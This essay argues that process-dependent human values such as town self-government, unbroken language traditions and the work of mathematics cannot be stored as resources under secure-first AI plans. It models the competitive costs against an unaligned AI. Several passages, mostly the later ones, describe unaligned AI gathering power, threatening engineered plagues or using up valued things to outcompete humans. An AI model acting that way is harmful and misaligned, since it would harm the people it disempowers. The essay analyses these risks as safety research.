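# Process-dependent human values and why they cannot wait until resources are secured

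## The plan of gathering resources first and deciding later

A process-dependent value is one whose satisfaction depends on who acts or decides, how, and when, as well as on the result. For example, some people want their town to govern itself and would object to an outsider governing it equally well. An outcome-based value depends only on the result. The wish that nobody in the town should go hungry is usually outcome-based.

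The difference bears on secure-first plans, a family of proposals about advanced artificial intelligence that put safety and resources first. AI systems would compete and gather resources for people during an accumulation period, and those people would decide only afterwards how to use the resources. The plans grew out of a worry about AI systems that pursue goals no human would endorse. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Researchers wanted to know how humans with aligned AI would fare in a long competition against unaligned AI.

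### Ninety-nine groups and one AI

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that humans can put at least 99% of the universe's resources to uses they like. Christiano credits the argument for this hope to Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher. If humans split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each as effective at acquiring influence, then all hundred competitors are in the same position. Each should end up with the same amount of influence, so the human groups together should have 99% of it.

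Taylor's version, in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, is a theorem about games in which each of *n* players chooses an action and the rules divide a total of 1 among them, with nobody receiving less than zero. The division may depend on some fact that no player knows. The theorem assumes the game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares and everyone else's share stays the same. For any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players has, given how the others choose, a way of playing that earns it at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total in expectation, whatever the unknown fact is. Christiano's case is *k* = 100.

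The proof gives the majority a strategy, which is to split into *k* − 1 groups the size of the opposing coalition and have each group copy the opponent's way of choosing, including any element of chance. Suppose the AI sends its mining machines to Mars with probability 0.7 and to the asteroid belt with probability 0.3. Each of the 99 human groups makes its own random draw with the same odds, without needing to know which place holds more metal. Because all hundred competitors draw with the same odds in the same world, they have the same expected share, and since the shares add up to 1, each expects 1/100. Members must act together within each group, as the AI's parts do, but the groups don't have to coordinate with one another. Taylor thought this mattered because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and a plan that relied on one big shared secret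 would be fragile.

"In expectation" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. An expected share of 99% could be a guaranteed 99%, or a 99% chance of everything and a 1% chance of nothing.

The theorem protects only large majorities. Taylor also constructed a symmetric game in which any majority can take almost everything. Only the players who pick the most popular of *k* possible actions receive anything. The majority agrees on one action at random, so an outsider has a 1 in *k* chance of matching it. No strategy can therefore guarantee minorities a proportional share in every game of this type. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that a majority can also fall short, because in some games a coalition of just under two thirds of the players cannot get more than half.

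Copying also requires the humans to know something about how the AI is playing. In the real world, a good move depends on one's circumstances, so a group in Norway cannot simply repeat what an AI did in Nevada. Taylor concluded that the groups would have to copy the AI's method of turning its circumstances into a resource-gathering strategy, and left open how anyone would identify that method.

### Influence without a purpose yet

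Christiano generalized the premise of this argument into the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures "a similar amount of flexible influence". The name comes from game theory. In certain symmetric two-player games, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then follow that strategy. In Christiano's version, the humans only need an equally good strategy of their own.

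Flexible influence is money, power or other resources whose use people can decide later. The word "flexible" matters because an unaligned AI may have a settled goal when humans do not. Imagine an AI whose goal is to cover as much land as possible with solar panels. It can judge every step by that goal without having to decide whether solar panels are worth having. The humans disagree about what the distant future should contain, and most of them have barely thought about it. Copying the AI's strategy literally would only get them solar panels, but they can copy the part that secures land, energy, computing power and political power, and hold these until they know what they want. The assumption therefore includes the claim that a good plan for steering the far future toward a fixed goal has a roughly equally effective counterpart for gaining resources with no goal attached.

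In the discussion under the essay, Christiano wrote that in this position a person would ask an AI to do something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". This request is much broader than telling the AI to start a car company because car companies are profitable. The person might not be able to tell which resources will be useful, or to follow the AI's reasons for choosing them. The AI would have to work out which resources to acquire, while leaving the person in control of whatever it gained.

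In that discussion, Wei Dai separated two claims that people had been making under one name. The narrow claim is that humans can capture a similar amount of flexible influence. The broader claim adds that, given the nature of the universe and human values, capturing this influence leads to an acceptable outcome. A group could get its full share of resources, making the narrow claim true, and still fail to get what it cared about. Christiano wrote that the assumption was something to grant for the sake of argument, and agreed that the research goal of making it true needed a different name. He also accepted that people care about more than long-run influence, and set their other preferences aside as a first approximation. The essay lists eleven ways the assumption might fail, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since argued that good values could lose a long competition even after researchers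 solve technical alignment.

### Thinking while the AIs compete

Christiano later described what people might do with the time that flexible influence gives them. The proposal distinguishes deliberation from competition. Deliberation is thinking about what one wants, learning about the world, talking with other people and settling disagreements. Competition is making money, building infrastructure, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. At present the two are hard to separate because competing changes people. It pushes communities to become good at winning, to hand work to whichever AI is available first, and to adopt whichever ideologies spread best. Christiano wanted to decouple the two, so that people's conclusions about the future would depend on their deliberation and as little as possible on who was winning.

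In Christiano's illustration, Alice and Bob are rivals who have not worked out what they want. They could agree to stop competing until they have, but the truce would have to cover economic development as well as fighting, since any growth might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano thought this would be hard to achieve. They could instead compete now and work out what they want afterward, as people can already do to some extent. But after many years of struggle, Alice and Bob will be different people when they do that thinking.

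Aligned AI would give them another option. Alice and Bob could each delegate the competing to AI systems that earn money, fight if necessary, and keep the two of them safe while they deliberate at their own pace. Eventually, their personal efforts would add so little to what their AIs can do that they would lose almost nothing by staying out of the contest. Once they had a clearer sense of what they wanted, they would direct the AIs to use the accumulated influence for it. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, Alice's AI can gather flexible influence about as well as any rival's, so she does not fall behind merely because she is undecided.

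The arrangement requires alignment. Without it, Alice's best way to compete might be to build AI systems that seek power for themselves and would eventually compete with her. It also requires AI systems competent enough to protect the people who are thinking from the effects of the competition. Even with both, Christiano expected the competition to interfere with their thinking, and he had no clean solution. For example, Alice learns from Bob by talking to him, but Bob can use the same conversation to manipulate her. The two may also talk slowly while their AIs compete fast, so that one of them becomes vastly more powerful before they reach an agreement. They would have done better to promise to treat each other decently before either knew who would come out ahead.

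In Christiano's picture, people keep deliberating for themselves while delegating everything else. They continue to live recognizable lives, raising new generations and gradually refining their norms. They leave the large questions to AI systems only when they are ready, many years after they first could. This resembles the long reflection, a proposed period of safety in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps.

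When Christiano wrote, AI systems could do little of the work that the plan assigns to them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human engineer roughly 12 hours, though the plausible range ran from about 5 hours to 66. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, described public models as still improving rapidly in the capabilities that bear on AI research. OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). AI systems are still weaker at judgment. AI models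 designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

### Results, and how people come by them

Secure-first plans deliberately leave open how the resources will eventually be used, but they are more specific about the accumulation period, when AI systems do most of the earning, building and fighting. Someone whose values are all outcome-based cares about this division of labor only for its results, while someone with process-dependent values may also care about who does the work.

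Two histories can end in exactly the same state and differ only in who made the decisions along the way. An outcome-based value gives no reason to prefer either history, while a process-dependent value may give a strong one. This distinction needs a narrow definition of "outcome", because one can always redescribe a process as a result. Once the residents have chosen a road, for example, it is a fact about the world that they chose it themselves. An outcome therefore has to be something one can describe without mentioning who produced it, how or when, such as the width of the road, the number of people with clean water or the average length of a life.

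Most people hold values of both kinds, often about the same thing. In a self-governing town, for example, residents meet to decide how to share the water, whether to widen the road and what to do about the school. They want clean water and a good school, which a capable administrator from elsewhere, human or AI, might provide more reliably than the meeting does. Many also want to make these decisions themselves. If the administrator made every choice the meeting would have made, the water would be just as clean, but the residents who valued self-government would still have lost it.

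Another example is a fishing village that keeps its own language and builds boats much as the villagers' grandparents did. The villagers would get some of what they want from recordings and a good dictionary, which preserve the language in one sense, and from a machine that builds boats to the old pattern. But when they talk about keeping their language, they mostly mean that parents speak it to their children, who answer in it and invent slang. A boat belongs to the craft partly because its builder learned the work from an older builder. The villagers also change their words and boats over time, without asking outsiders.

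People also value mathematics both for its results and for the process of doing it. A mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true can learn that from a correct proof, whatever its source, and an engineer who relies on the theorem usually needs nothing else. But the mathematician may also want to find the proof, or at least want there to be people who understand it, argue about which problems deserve attention and teach students to go further. A complete list of true theorems would show whether the conjecture is true, but it could exist without anyone practicing or understanding mathematics.

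## Why some values cannot be stored as resources

Flexible influence makes up for a delay only if what people put off is still available afterwards. A mathematician who only wants to know which theorems are true can leave the proving to AI systems and read the answers in fifty years, but one who wants to find the proofs herself will be too late, because the AI systems will already have found them.

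### A test for what can wait

A value is bankable if some finite amount of later resources would fully make up for postponing it. Let *V*(act) be how much of the valued thing its holder gets by pursuing it from today. Let *V*(wait, *R*) be how much the holder gets by leaving the matter to AI systems until the accumulation period ends, then receiving resources *R* to spend on it. The value is bankable if *V*(wait, *R*) is at least as large as *V*(act) for some finite *R*.

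Suppose a society wants a city-sized telescope, and nobody minds whether it opens in this century or the next. The society loses nothing by waiting as long as it can afford the telescope later, and it may get a better one. The price can be enormous but must be finite, because some things cannot be bought at any price.

Sometimes more resources bring the holder ever closer to what they wanted without fully achieving it, as when restorers work on a damaged fresco. Strictly, such a value fails the test, though the gap may become too small for anyone to mind. A useful measure of the loss is therefore *V*(act) minus the highest level that *V*(wait, *R*) approaches as *R* grows. This loss is zero for the fresco, but it can be large for values such as self-government, and it stays the same however rich the holder becomes.

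The test applies to each value separately. A resident might accept a generous payment for ten years without a vote and later be glad of it because the money bought things they wanted more, but the ten years of votes are still gone. An activity counts as postponed only if AI systems take it over. In Christiano's picture, people go on raising children and refining their norms during the accumulation period, so someone who cares only about those activities loses nothing.

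### Authorship, timing and continuity

Some values cannot be stored as resources because they require a certain person or group to act. *The Reasons We Can Share*, by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1993), discusses a scholar's ambition to write a book on Kant's ethics so good that every ethics class will require it. The scholar thinks somebody should write this book, and she wants to be the one who does. She is not simply vain, since it would not satisfy her if classes assigned a bad book with her name on it. If an AI system writes the book during the accumulation period, later resources could still give the scholar a quiet house and ten free years, but the classes would already have the book they need.

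People who value making a choice themselves can sometimes postpone it. A town that wants to choose its own flag can do so in thirty years if nobody has chosen one for it by then. Waiting becomes a problem when someone will do the work in the meantime. Pipes burst and schools need teachers, so a town cannot go ungoverned for thirty years, and whoever governs it makes decisions that the residents would otherwise have made.

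Korsgaard also argued that if the wish to be the author were a reason for action in its own right, the scholar would have a reason to stop her rivals from writing the book. Korsgaard called this a perversion of ambition. By the same reasoning, a mathematician who hopes to find a proof has no good reason to withhold an AI's proof from people who need it. The residents of a town have a stronger claim to make decisions about its water and school, because those decisions concern the conditions under which they live. Thomas Nagel, whose views Korsgaard was examining, thought that people have special authority over what their own lives are like, but not over whether a campus should put up a statue of them.

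It is less obvious what someone has to do to count as the author of a decision. *Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2018) defines interference as having one's outcome determined by someone else's preferences. An administrator who always did what the residents wanted would not interfere in this sense, because the residents would have got a narrower road if they had wanted one. Residents who object only to interference can therefore have what they want throughout the accumulation period, provided that the administrator follows their wishes. Residents who would still object want to make the decisions themselves.

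Other values cannot be stored because they require something to happen within a certain life or period. A seventy-year-old may want a say in the school her grandchildren attend. In thirty years she will probably be dead, and her grandchildren will have left school long before. If AI systems develop medicines that keep her alive, she could help run a school then, but it would teach different children. Timing can matter even to people who do not care who acts, such as someone in pain who wants relief this week from anybody who can provide it.

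Continuity means that a practice continues without a break. If one generation in the fishing village grows up without its language, the village could later hire excellent teachers and use the recordings to bring up fluent speakers. That would be worth a great deal, but the line from parent to child would still have a gap. How much skill survives such a gap is a separate question, and the answer depends on the craft or language. Continuity also requires less of any one person than authorship does. No particular villager has to build boats, as long as somebody always learns from somebody who does.

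| Value | What later resources could buy | What they could not buy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town self-government | Clean water, a good school, self-government from then on | The decisions of the accumulation period | Authorship and timing |
| Village language and boats | Recordings, lessons, boats built to the old pattern | An unbroken line of speakers and builders | Continuity |
| Mathematics | Proofs, and time to study them | Finding those proofs first; an unbroken community of mathematicians | Authorship and continuity |
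| Health | Better medicine for people alive at that time | Years already spent ill, and the lives of people who died | Timing |
| Wealth | Most of what people want money for | Purchases tied to a date, such as a child's schooling | Timing |
| Knowledge | Answers | Having worked them out, or having had them when they were needed | Authorship and timing |

Wealth comes closest to passing the test. Health and knowledge pass only in part, although almost any plan would include them. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) borrows John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, intelligence, freedom of thought, free choice of occupation and material wealth. As primary goods for a whole society, MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to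 avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe.

Being useful for nearly every purpose does not mean these goods can be saved up. Someone who spends thirty years without a free choice of occupation does not get thirty years of extra choices afterwards. Safety is also something a society needs every year, but this favors secure-first plans, because later spending on safety cannot help if a catastrophe has already killed everyone.

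### Nozick's machines

The test assumes that people care about more than results. To examine this assumption, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined scientists who could give people any experience they wanted, in *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years the customer comes out, for ten minutes or ten hours, to choose the next two years of experiences from a large library. Inside the tank, customers believe that it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others.

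Nozick thought people would refuse to plug into the experience machine for life, for several reasons. They want to do certain things, and often want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for decades is brave or kind. Finally, life in the tank would confine them to a reality that other people made.

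This is an argument against the view that only experiences matter, which a supporter of a secure-first plan need not hold. The plan would put real water in the pipes, so a supporter could agree with everything Nozick wrote about the tank and still think it makes no difference who laid the pipes.

Nozick also imagined machines without these defects. A transformation machine would turn people into whatever sort of person they wished to be. Nozick thought nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, so something besides experience and character must matter. Perhaps people want to make a difference in the world. A result machine would satisfy that wish by producing whatever real-world results a person would have produced, including their contribution to joint activities. A resident could stay at home while the town meeting reached the decision it would have reached with the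 resident's vote. This case is almost the same as that of the administrator who makes every choice the meeting would have made.

What disturbed Nozick about all of these machines was "their living of our lives for us." He tentatively suggested that looking for one more function the machines lacked might be a mistake, because perhaps people want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality. The result machine gets only a sentence in the passage, but it isolates the question very well because it holds the results fixed and takes away only the person's own activity. However, the passage offers no further argument to a reader who would happily use the machine.

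In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick returned to the experience machine and qualified his argument in two ways that matter for secure-first plans. The first is that the question is about plugging in for the rest of one's life. Nozick had no objection to trying the machine for a while, and thought a person might learn something from it. Secure-first plans also promise that the handover will end, so an objection to a lifetime in the machine does not automatically apply to them. Much depends on how long the handover lasts, since thirty years is most of an adult life but a short time in the history of a town.

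The other qualification is that refusing the machine shows only that life inside it would not be the best life. People might still prefer that life to torture. Similarly, someone can regret thirty years without self-government and still prefer them to losing everything to an unaligned AI.

Nozick thought that most people would prefer a life in which happiness rises to one in which it falls, given the same total, and would give up some total happiness for the rising one. Someone with this preference would even welcome a delay, because thirty lean years followed by forty rich ones would be better for them than the reverse.

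### Can a whole history count as the outcome?

*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) shows that people who choose whatever leads to the result they like best, as economists often describe them, can still care about who does the choosing. In Amartya Sen's example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host insisted on their taking the one very comfortable chair, but will not rush over and grab it. This looks inconsistent if only the final seating matters, which Sen called the culmination outcome. But the guest can consistently rank what Sen called comprehensive outcomes, which also include how the seating came about and who chose it. The guest ranks being given the chair above taking a worse one, and taking a worse one above grabbing the best.

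The example also shows that caring about process does not always mean wanting to choose. Sen's guest would rather have somebody else decide. A town might likewise be relieved to have an outsider settle a quarrel between two of its families.

Sen also argued that the act of choosing matters because people may have to choose before they have finished making up their minds. Secure-first plans let people put off deciding what to do with the distant future, but they cannot put off deciding who runs the town in the meantime, because handing it to an AI system is itself a decision.

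Sen's idea of a comprehensive outcome leads to the most serious objection to the claim that some values cannot be stored as resources. If an outcome can include how it came about, then every process-dependent value is a preference about outcomes. On this view, the residents prefer histories in which they governed themselves, and an AI system could pursue that preference along with their wish for clean water.

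Philosophers call this kind of rewriting consequentializing. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends on how good its outcome is, yet breaking a promise seems wrong even when it does no harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains, they can reply by counting the broken promise itself as a bad feature of the outcome. This method applies very widely. For example, one can rewrite a morality based on the Ten Commandments by ranking outcomes in which the agent breaks a commandment below those in which the agent does not. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* discusses James Dreier's thesis that every plausible moral view has an equivalent of this kind. Campbell Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* that some views do not. The dispute hardly matters for self-government, because one can easily rank outcomes partly by who decided.

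MacAskill uses "outcome" in this broad sense, to mean "the whole history of a society", when describing viatopia, a society on track for a future close to the best possible. MacAskill's example is a dictator who seizes power and then uses it benevolently. Some people would deny that such a future could be close to the best, because of how it began, and the broad definition lets them express that objection as a judgment about the outcome.

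Counting the past as part of the outcome is valid, but it does not allow the values to be stored as resources. Each history has two parts, one before the accumulation period ends and one after. Let *p* be thirty years in which the residents govern themselves, *q* thirty years under an AI administrator, and *f* whatever happens next. The residents' ranking gives each complete history a score, *u*(*p*, *f*) or *u*(*q*, *f*). If they wait, their resources let them choose *f* after thirty years. Greater resources give them more futures to choose from, but no amount can turn *q* into *p*. Self-government can be stored as resources only if one of these futures makes *u*(*q*, *f*) as high as the score they would have reached by starting with *p*. Counting the past as part of the outcome does not create such a future.

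In a footnote to *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Muñoz points out that in a single choice, the past is the same whatever the agent does. Even if it counts as part of an outcome, it cannot make one option better than another. The same is true for people who have just received their resources, because the past thirty years are the same whichever option they choose.

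Suppose the residents give each possible history of the town one point per year of self-government, and the town will last 100 years. If they start governing themselves now, they can score 100 points. If they wait 30 years, they can score at most 70, however rich they are. But if their wealth could make the town last 130 years, they could still score 100. Residents who count this way and can buy enough extra years can therefore postpone self-government without losing any of its value.

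Many people would not count in this way. A parent may care about governing the town while their children are growing up, and extra years of governing it in the next century would not replace those. Someone who values an unbroken tradition might rate any history with a gap far below one without. Someone who shares the view in MacAskill's dictator example may think a seizure of power makes everything that follows less valuable, a loss that a longer future does not repair.

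Researchers face a related difficulty when they specify what an AI system should pursue. A standard method scores each step separately, based on the state of the world and the action taken, and adds up the scores. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, this works only if the description of each state includes everything relevant about the past. Otherwise the method has trouble expressing a wish to keep a promise, because a kept promise and a broken one may leave the world looking the same.

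Scoring whole sequences removes that restriction, but allows too many explanations of the same behavior. Suppose someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. The purchases could reflect a preference for apples, but they fit equally well with a preference for exactly that sequence and no other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend methods between the two, including reward machines, which keep track of a few facts about what has already happened and score each step accordingly. For the fishing village, a reward machine could start in a state called "unbroken" and switch permanently to "broken" when a generation grows up without the language. An AI system gathering resources for the villagers would need information about that switch before it happened.

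The rewriting also weakens the case for the plan it was meant to defend. Muñoz argues that consequentialism is compelling only to people who see acting as a way of producing outcomes, and that they abandon this view once they count an act as bad despite its good effects. Similarly, gathering resources first seems safe on the assumption that more resources mean more of whatever people turn out to want. That assumption can fail once their ranking includes who did the gathering and governing, because a history with more resources can then rank lower.

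### Is the process only a means?

Someone might still suspect that people value process only because it usually brings good results. Residents generally know their own town better than outsiders do, and outsiders with power have often used that power to benefit themselves. A people that learned this over many generations might come to insist on self-government without remembering why. If AI systems were competent and faithful, this reason for self-government would disappear, and people's attachment to it might reasonably disappear too.

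This works as a general objection only if people's attachment would fade once they were sure the results would be at least as good, and if they would be content with that change on reflection. The result machine lets people imagine having that certainty, and many still feel uneasy about it. Their unease is not decisive, because someone who has learned over a lifetime to distrust outsiders may be unable to imagine one who never fails. Nozick warned readers about the opposite error. People who say they would enter the experience machine should ask whether they first wanted to refuse, and overruled that impulse only because they already believed that nothing but experience could matter.

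The claim that process is never more than a means is harder to reconcile with evidence about what people will pay. In an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, participants valued the right to decide at about 20% of the stake, on top of its effect on their results. The experiment does not show how much people would pay to run a town. The objection is probably right about some people. A resident who thinks it through may find that what mattered was honest accounts and a decent school, and that resident can wait without losing much.

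Even purely practical reasons for taking part do not always allow for delay. If people learn to make decisions together by running a town, residents who have not done so for thirty years may use their new resources badly.

### More people, later

The other objection is that although present people would lose something they value for its own sake, many more people could have it later. A secure and wealthy civilization might contain thousands of self-governing towns for every one that exists today, and more mathematicians than there are people now. If waiting makes such a future more likely, thirty years without self-government in today's towns may seem like a small loss.

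This argument depends on goods adding up across people, and philosophers disagree about whether they do. Korsgaard distinguishes two views of values that everyone has reason to respect. On one view, happiness is good in itself, wherever it occurs, and the happiness of two people is better than that of one. On the other, which Korsgaard favors, whatever is good is good for someone. Your happiness is good for you and mine is good for me, but there is nobody for whom the sum is good. People who take this view can care about future towns, but will not accept that enough of them would make up for what this town's residents lose.

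The argument also works only if present people treat a future town's self-government as a substitute for their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel case in which Abe could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking one of his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, but most people think Abe should keep his word. One explanation is that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises. Residents may feel a similar responsibility for their own town, and think it wrong to give up governing it so that two other towns can govern themselves.

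The numbers still matter. Most people who think that Abe should keep a promise would change their minds if breaking it saved a million lives, and a plan that prevented human extinction would have a similarly strong claim. Anyone defending the handover on these grounds would have to show that it makes the larger future more likely, and that no arrangement that keeps the town meeting would do nearly as well. Even if the handover were justified, the residents would still bear the loss, and they could reasonably ask for it to be as short and narrow as safety allowed. They would have no reason to ask for this if resources could fully make up for what they lost.

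## What keeping these values costs in competition

People who keep governing their town or building their own boats during the accumulation period put time and resources into something other than growth. A rival that cares only about growth will gain on them. How much it gains depends on what they spend on living now, how long they take to make decisions, which methods they refuse to use, and how much protection they need.

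Christiano's 2019 essay discusses spending under the last of its eleven possible failures, "Other preferences". Suppose an AI with 1% of resources puts everything into future influence, while the humans with 99% invest only a tenth and use the rest for other things they care about. The humans' 9.9 units then compete with the AI's 1, so the AI's share rises to 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%.

Humans can spend a large share of their resources before their position suffers badly. If they invest half and spend the rest, the AI ends up with about 2% of the total instead of 1%. The AI would draw level only if humans invested as little as 1%.

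### Costs that people pay once

Christiano described this as a one-time advantage for the AI. Once the humans have taken out what they want for other purposes, their remaining 9.9 units can grow as fast as the AI's 1 unit, because they can use the same methods. The ratio then stays the same however long the competition lasts. Christiano simplifies by treating people who care about both the present and the distant future as a smaller group who care only about the future, and Taylor's argument applies to that group.

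The simplification assumes that people never draw on the invested resources again, but a town needs clean water every year. A fixed yearly expense can still be treated as a one-time cost. Suppose everyone earns a return of *r* a year and the humans spend *c* units a year. They can set aside an endowment of *c*/*r*, live on its returns, and reinvest everything else just as the AI does. If they spend 4 units a year and earn 5%, the endowment has to be 80 units. That leaves them 19 units to compete with, and the AI ends up with 5% of the resources in the contest. These humans spend about four-fifths of their income, roughly the share of output that people consume today, according to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

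With faster growth, a smaller endowment can fund the same spending. Using US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another, Binder estimated that an economy could double its output about once a year if machines did all the work. That is a continuously compounded return of about 69% a year. An endowment of less than 6 units would then fund 4 units of spending a year, and the AI would finish with barely more than its original 1%. People might want much more than they have now, and Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But even if the humans spent 40 units a year, the AI would finish with only about 2%.

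### Costs that compound

People may instead spend a fixed share of their returns, so that their spending rises with their wealth. The two sides' wealth then grows at different rates for as long as the competition lasts. If *d* is the gap between their yearly growth rates, the humans' lead after *t* years is 99*e*^(−*dt*) to 1. The AI catches up after ln(99)/*d* years, or about 4.6/*d*. This takes 460 years if the gap is 1% a year, 46 years if it is 10%, and 4.6 years if it is 100%. After twice as long, the humans hold only 1% of the combined wealth.

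A bigger lead at the start helps little. Humans who began with 99.9% of resources would stay ahead only about 50% longer than humans who began with 99%.

Christiano described this kind of compounding six years earlier, in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). More patient investors eventually accumulate much of the wealth, so over enough time, preferences about the near future, such as the wish to govern one's town this year, lose their influence. Christiano's later claim about a one-time advantage is compatible with this only if people keep their long-term investments separate from their spending, as the endowment does.

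Patient savers do not already own everything, partly because when rich people accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of a third hammer, which is of little use to someone with two hands. Once robots can replace workers, accumulating capital no longer lowers its returns in this way, and Trammell expects persistent savers to grow ever richer relative to everyone else.

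Estimates of how fast that economy would grow vary widely, and so do the gaps they imply. The research organization RAND compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it acts autonomously and can replace them, and found that autonomous AI could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. With that gap, a 99-to-1 lead would last about 120 years. RAND presented its results as an upper bound, but Binder's figures imply a much larger gap. On those figures, an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months instead of every year, so *d* would be about 28% and the lead would be gone in 17 years.

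OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas yearly doublings. If fully reinvested wealth grew at these rates, humans who spent half their returns would keep their lead for about 96 years at 10%, 35 years at 30% and 13 years with yearly doublings. Growth might speed up well before machines can do everything. In a model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

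The AI can catch up only if growth continues for long enough. Over the 17 years in Binder's case, the AI's holdings would grow to nearly 100,000 times their original size, and the world economy to nearly 2,000 times. Binder assumed that technology doesn't change, but expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings. If a lack of materials or energy stopped growth after the AI's holdings had doubled ten times, it would have about 14% of the world economy.

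All these calculations also assume that an economy's size has no effect on its growth rate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether larger economies might grow faster, because they can put more output into making new workers. In the simplest version of this idea, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The humans' 99 units would then outgrow the AI's 1 unit even if the humans reinvested only a tenth of their returns. But the humans would get this benefit only if they acted as one bloc and neither traded with the AI nor let it copy their technology. Forethought thinks copying may well let smaller economies keep up, and that only a large, coordinated effort could prevent it.

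### Decisions that take calendar time

If humans spend a fixed share of their returns, speeding up the whole economy does not change how many times the AI must double its wealth to catch up. Humans who spend half their returns double their wealth half as often as the AI does, so their lead lasts for about 13 of the AI's doublings, whether each doubling takes months or centuries.

Slow decisions set the humans back more when growth is faster. The table shows how long a 99-to-1 lead would last if the humans reinvested everything but left their resources idle for six months after each doubling while they agreed on what to build next.

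| Time the AI takes to double its resources | If humans spend half their returns | If humans take six months to decide after each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | About 400 years | About 12,000 years |
| 1 year | About 13 years | About 20 years |
| 1 month | About 13 months | About 8 months |

Countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years in recent history, so a town can spend six months arguing about a road without falling behind. If output doubled every year, adding a six-month argument to each doubling would cut the growth rate by a third. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the amount of physical labor could eventually double in days or weeks. If that happened, people who insisted on approving each round of investment would drop out of the competition almost at once.

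The delay would matter much less if nobody else were competing. Christiano pointed out that astronomical events take billions of years, while human decisions might move the settlement of space by only a few decades. Waiting for a meeting therefore loses very little of the universe's resources, but it may let a competitor settle space first.

Slow decisions leave resources idle only if investment has to wait for them. A town can argue for six months about its school while AI systems keep investing its savings. The competitive loss is large when people want to direct the growth itself, for example by choosing which factories to build. They could reduce this loss by dividing decisions with AI systems so that fewer decisions hold up investment.

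### Methods people refuse to use

Someone who refuses to use a profitable method gives up the extra return. If fraud would raise returns from 10% to 11%, an honest investor falls behind by about 1% a year, and one who already saves everything cannot catch up by saving more. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Carlsmith gives lying, cheating, stealing, and strategies that involve exploitation or suffering as examples of such methods. Carlsmith thinks disadvantages of this kind, which remain after researchers have solved alignment, are the clearest way to understand the worry known as gradual disempowerment.

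Agreements remove some of these disadvantages. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so each has a reason to accept a treaty. But Carlsmith also imagines rivals that want growth for its own sake and might burn all of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1% faster. A person who wanted the galaxy for something other than growth would not do this, and could not persuade the rival to stop, because the rival does not regard the burning as a loss.

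In the comments under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai suggested that an AI might gather resources most efficiently by running programs that suffer. It might choose this method deliberately because humans would be unwilling to copy it. Christiano was not sure that this deliberate choice was possible.

Wei Dai also considered an AI that gets what it wants by using up things humans will later want. An aligned AI that copied this strategy would destroy the same things, and people would work out what they valued only after it was gone. Wei Dai then set the case aside, because Christiano had proposed the arrangement only for an interim, perhaps a thousand years, before anyone used most of the universe's resources. That answer works for distant stars but not for a village's fishing grounds or its last fluent speakers, which could be gone within decades. The villagers can keep them only by refusing to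 copy the AI and giving up whatever it gains from using them up.

### People who have to be there

Two other failures on Christiano's list concern human weakness. An AI that cares only about something like making paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people need. Its rivals have to keep people alive, partly because people want to live and partly because an AI that serves people needs them alive to learn what they want. Christiano noted that machines might be vulnerable too, since they depend on complicated infrastructure. He accepted in the comments that people who actually wanted an empty universe would have a further advantage.

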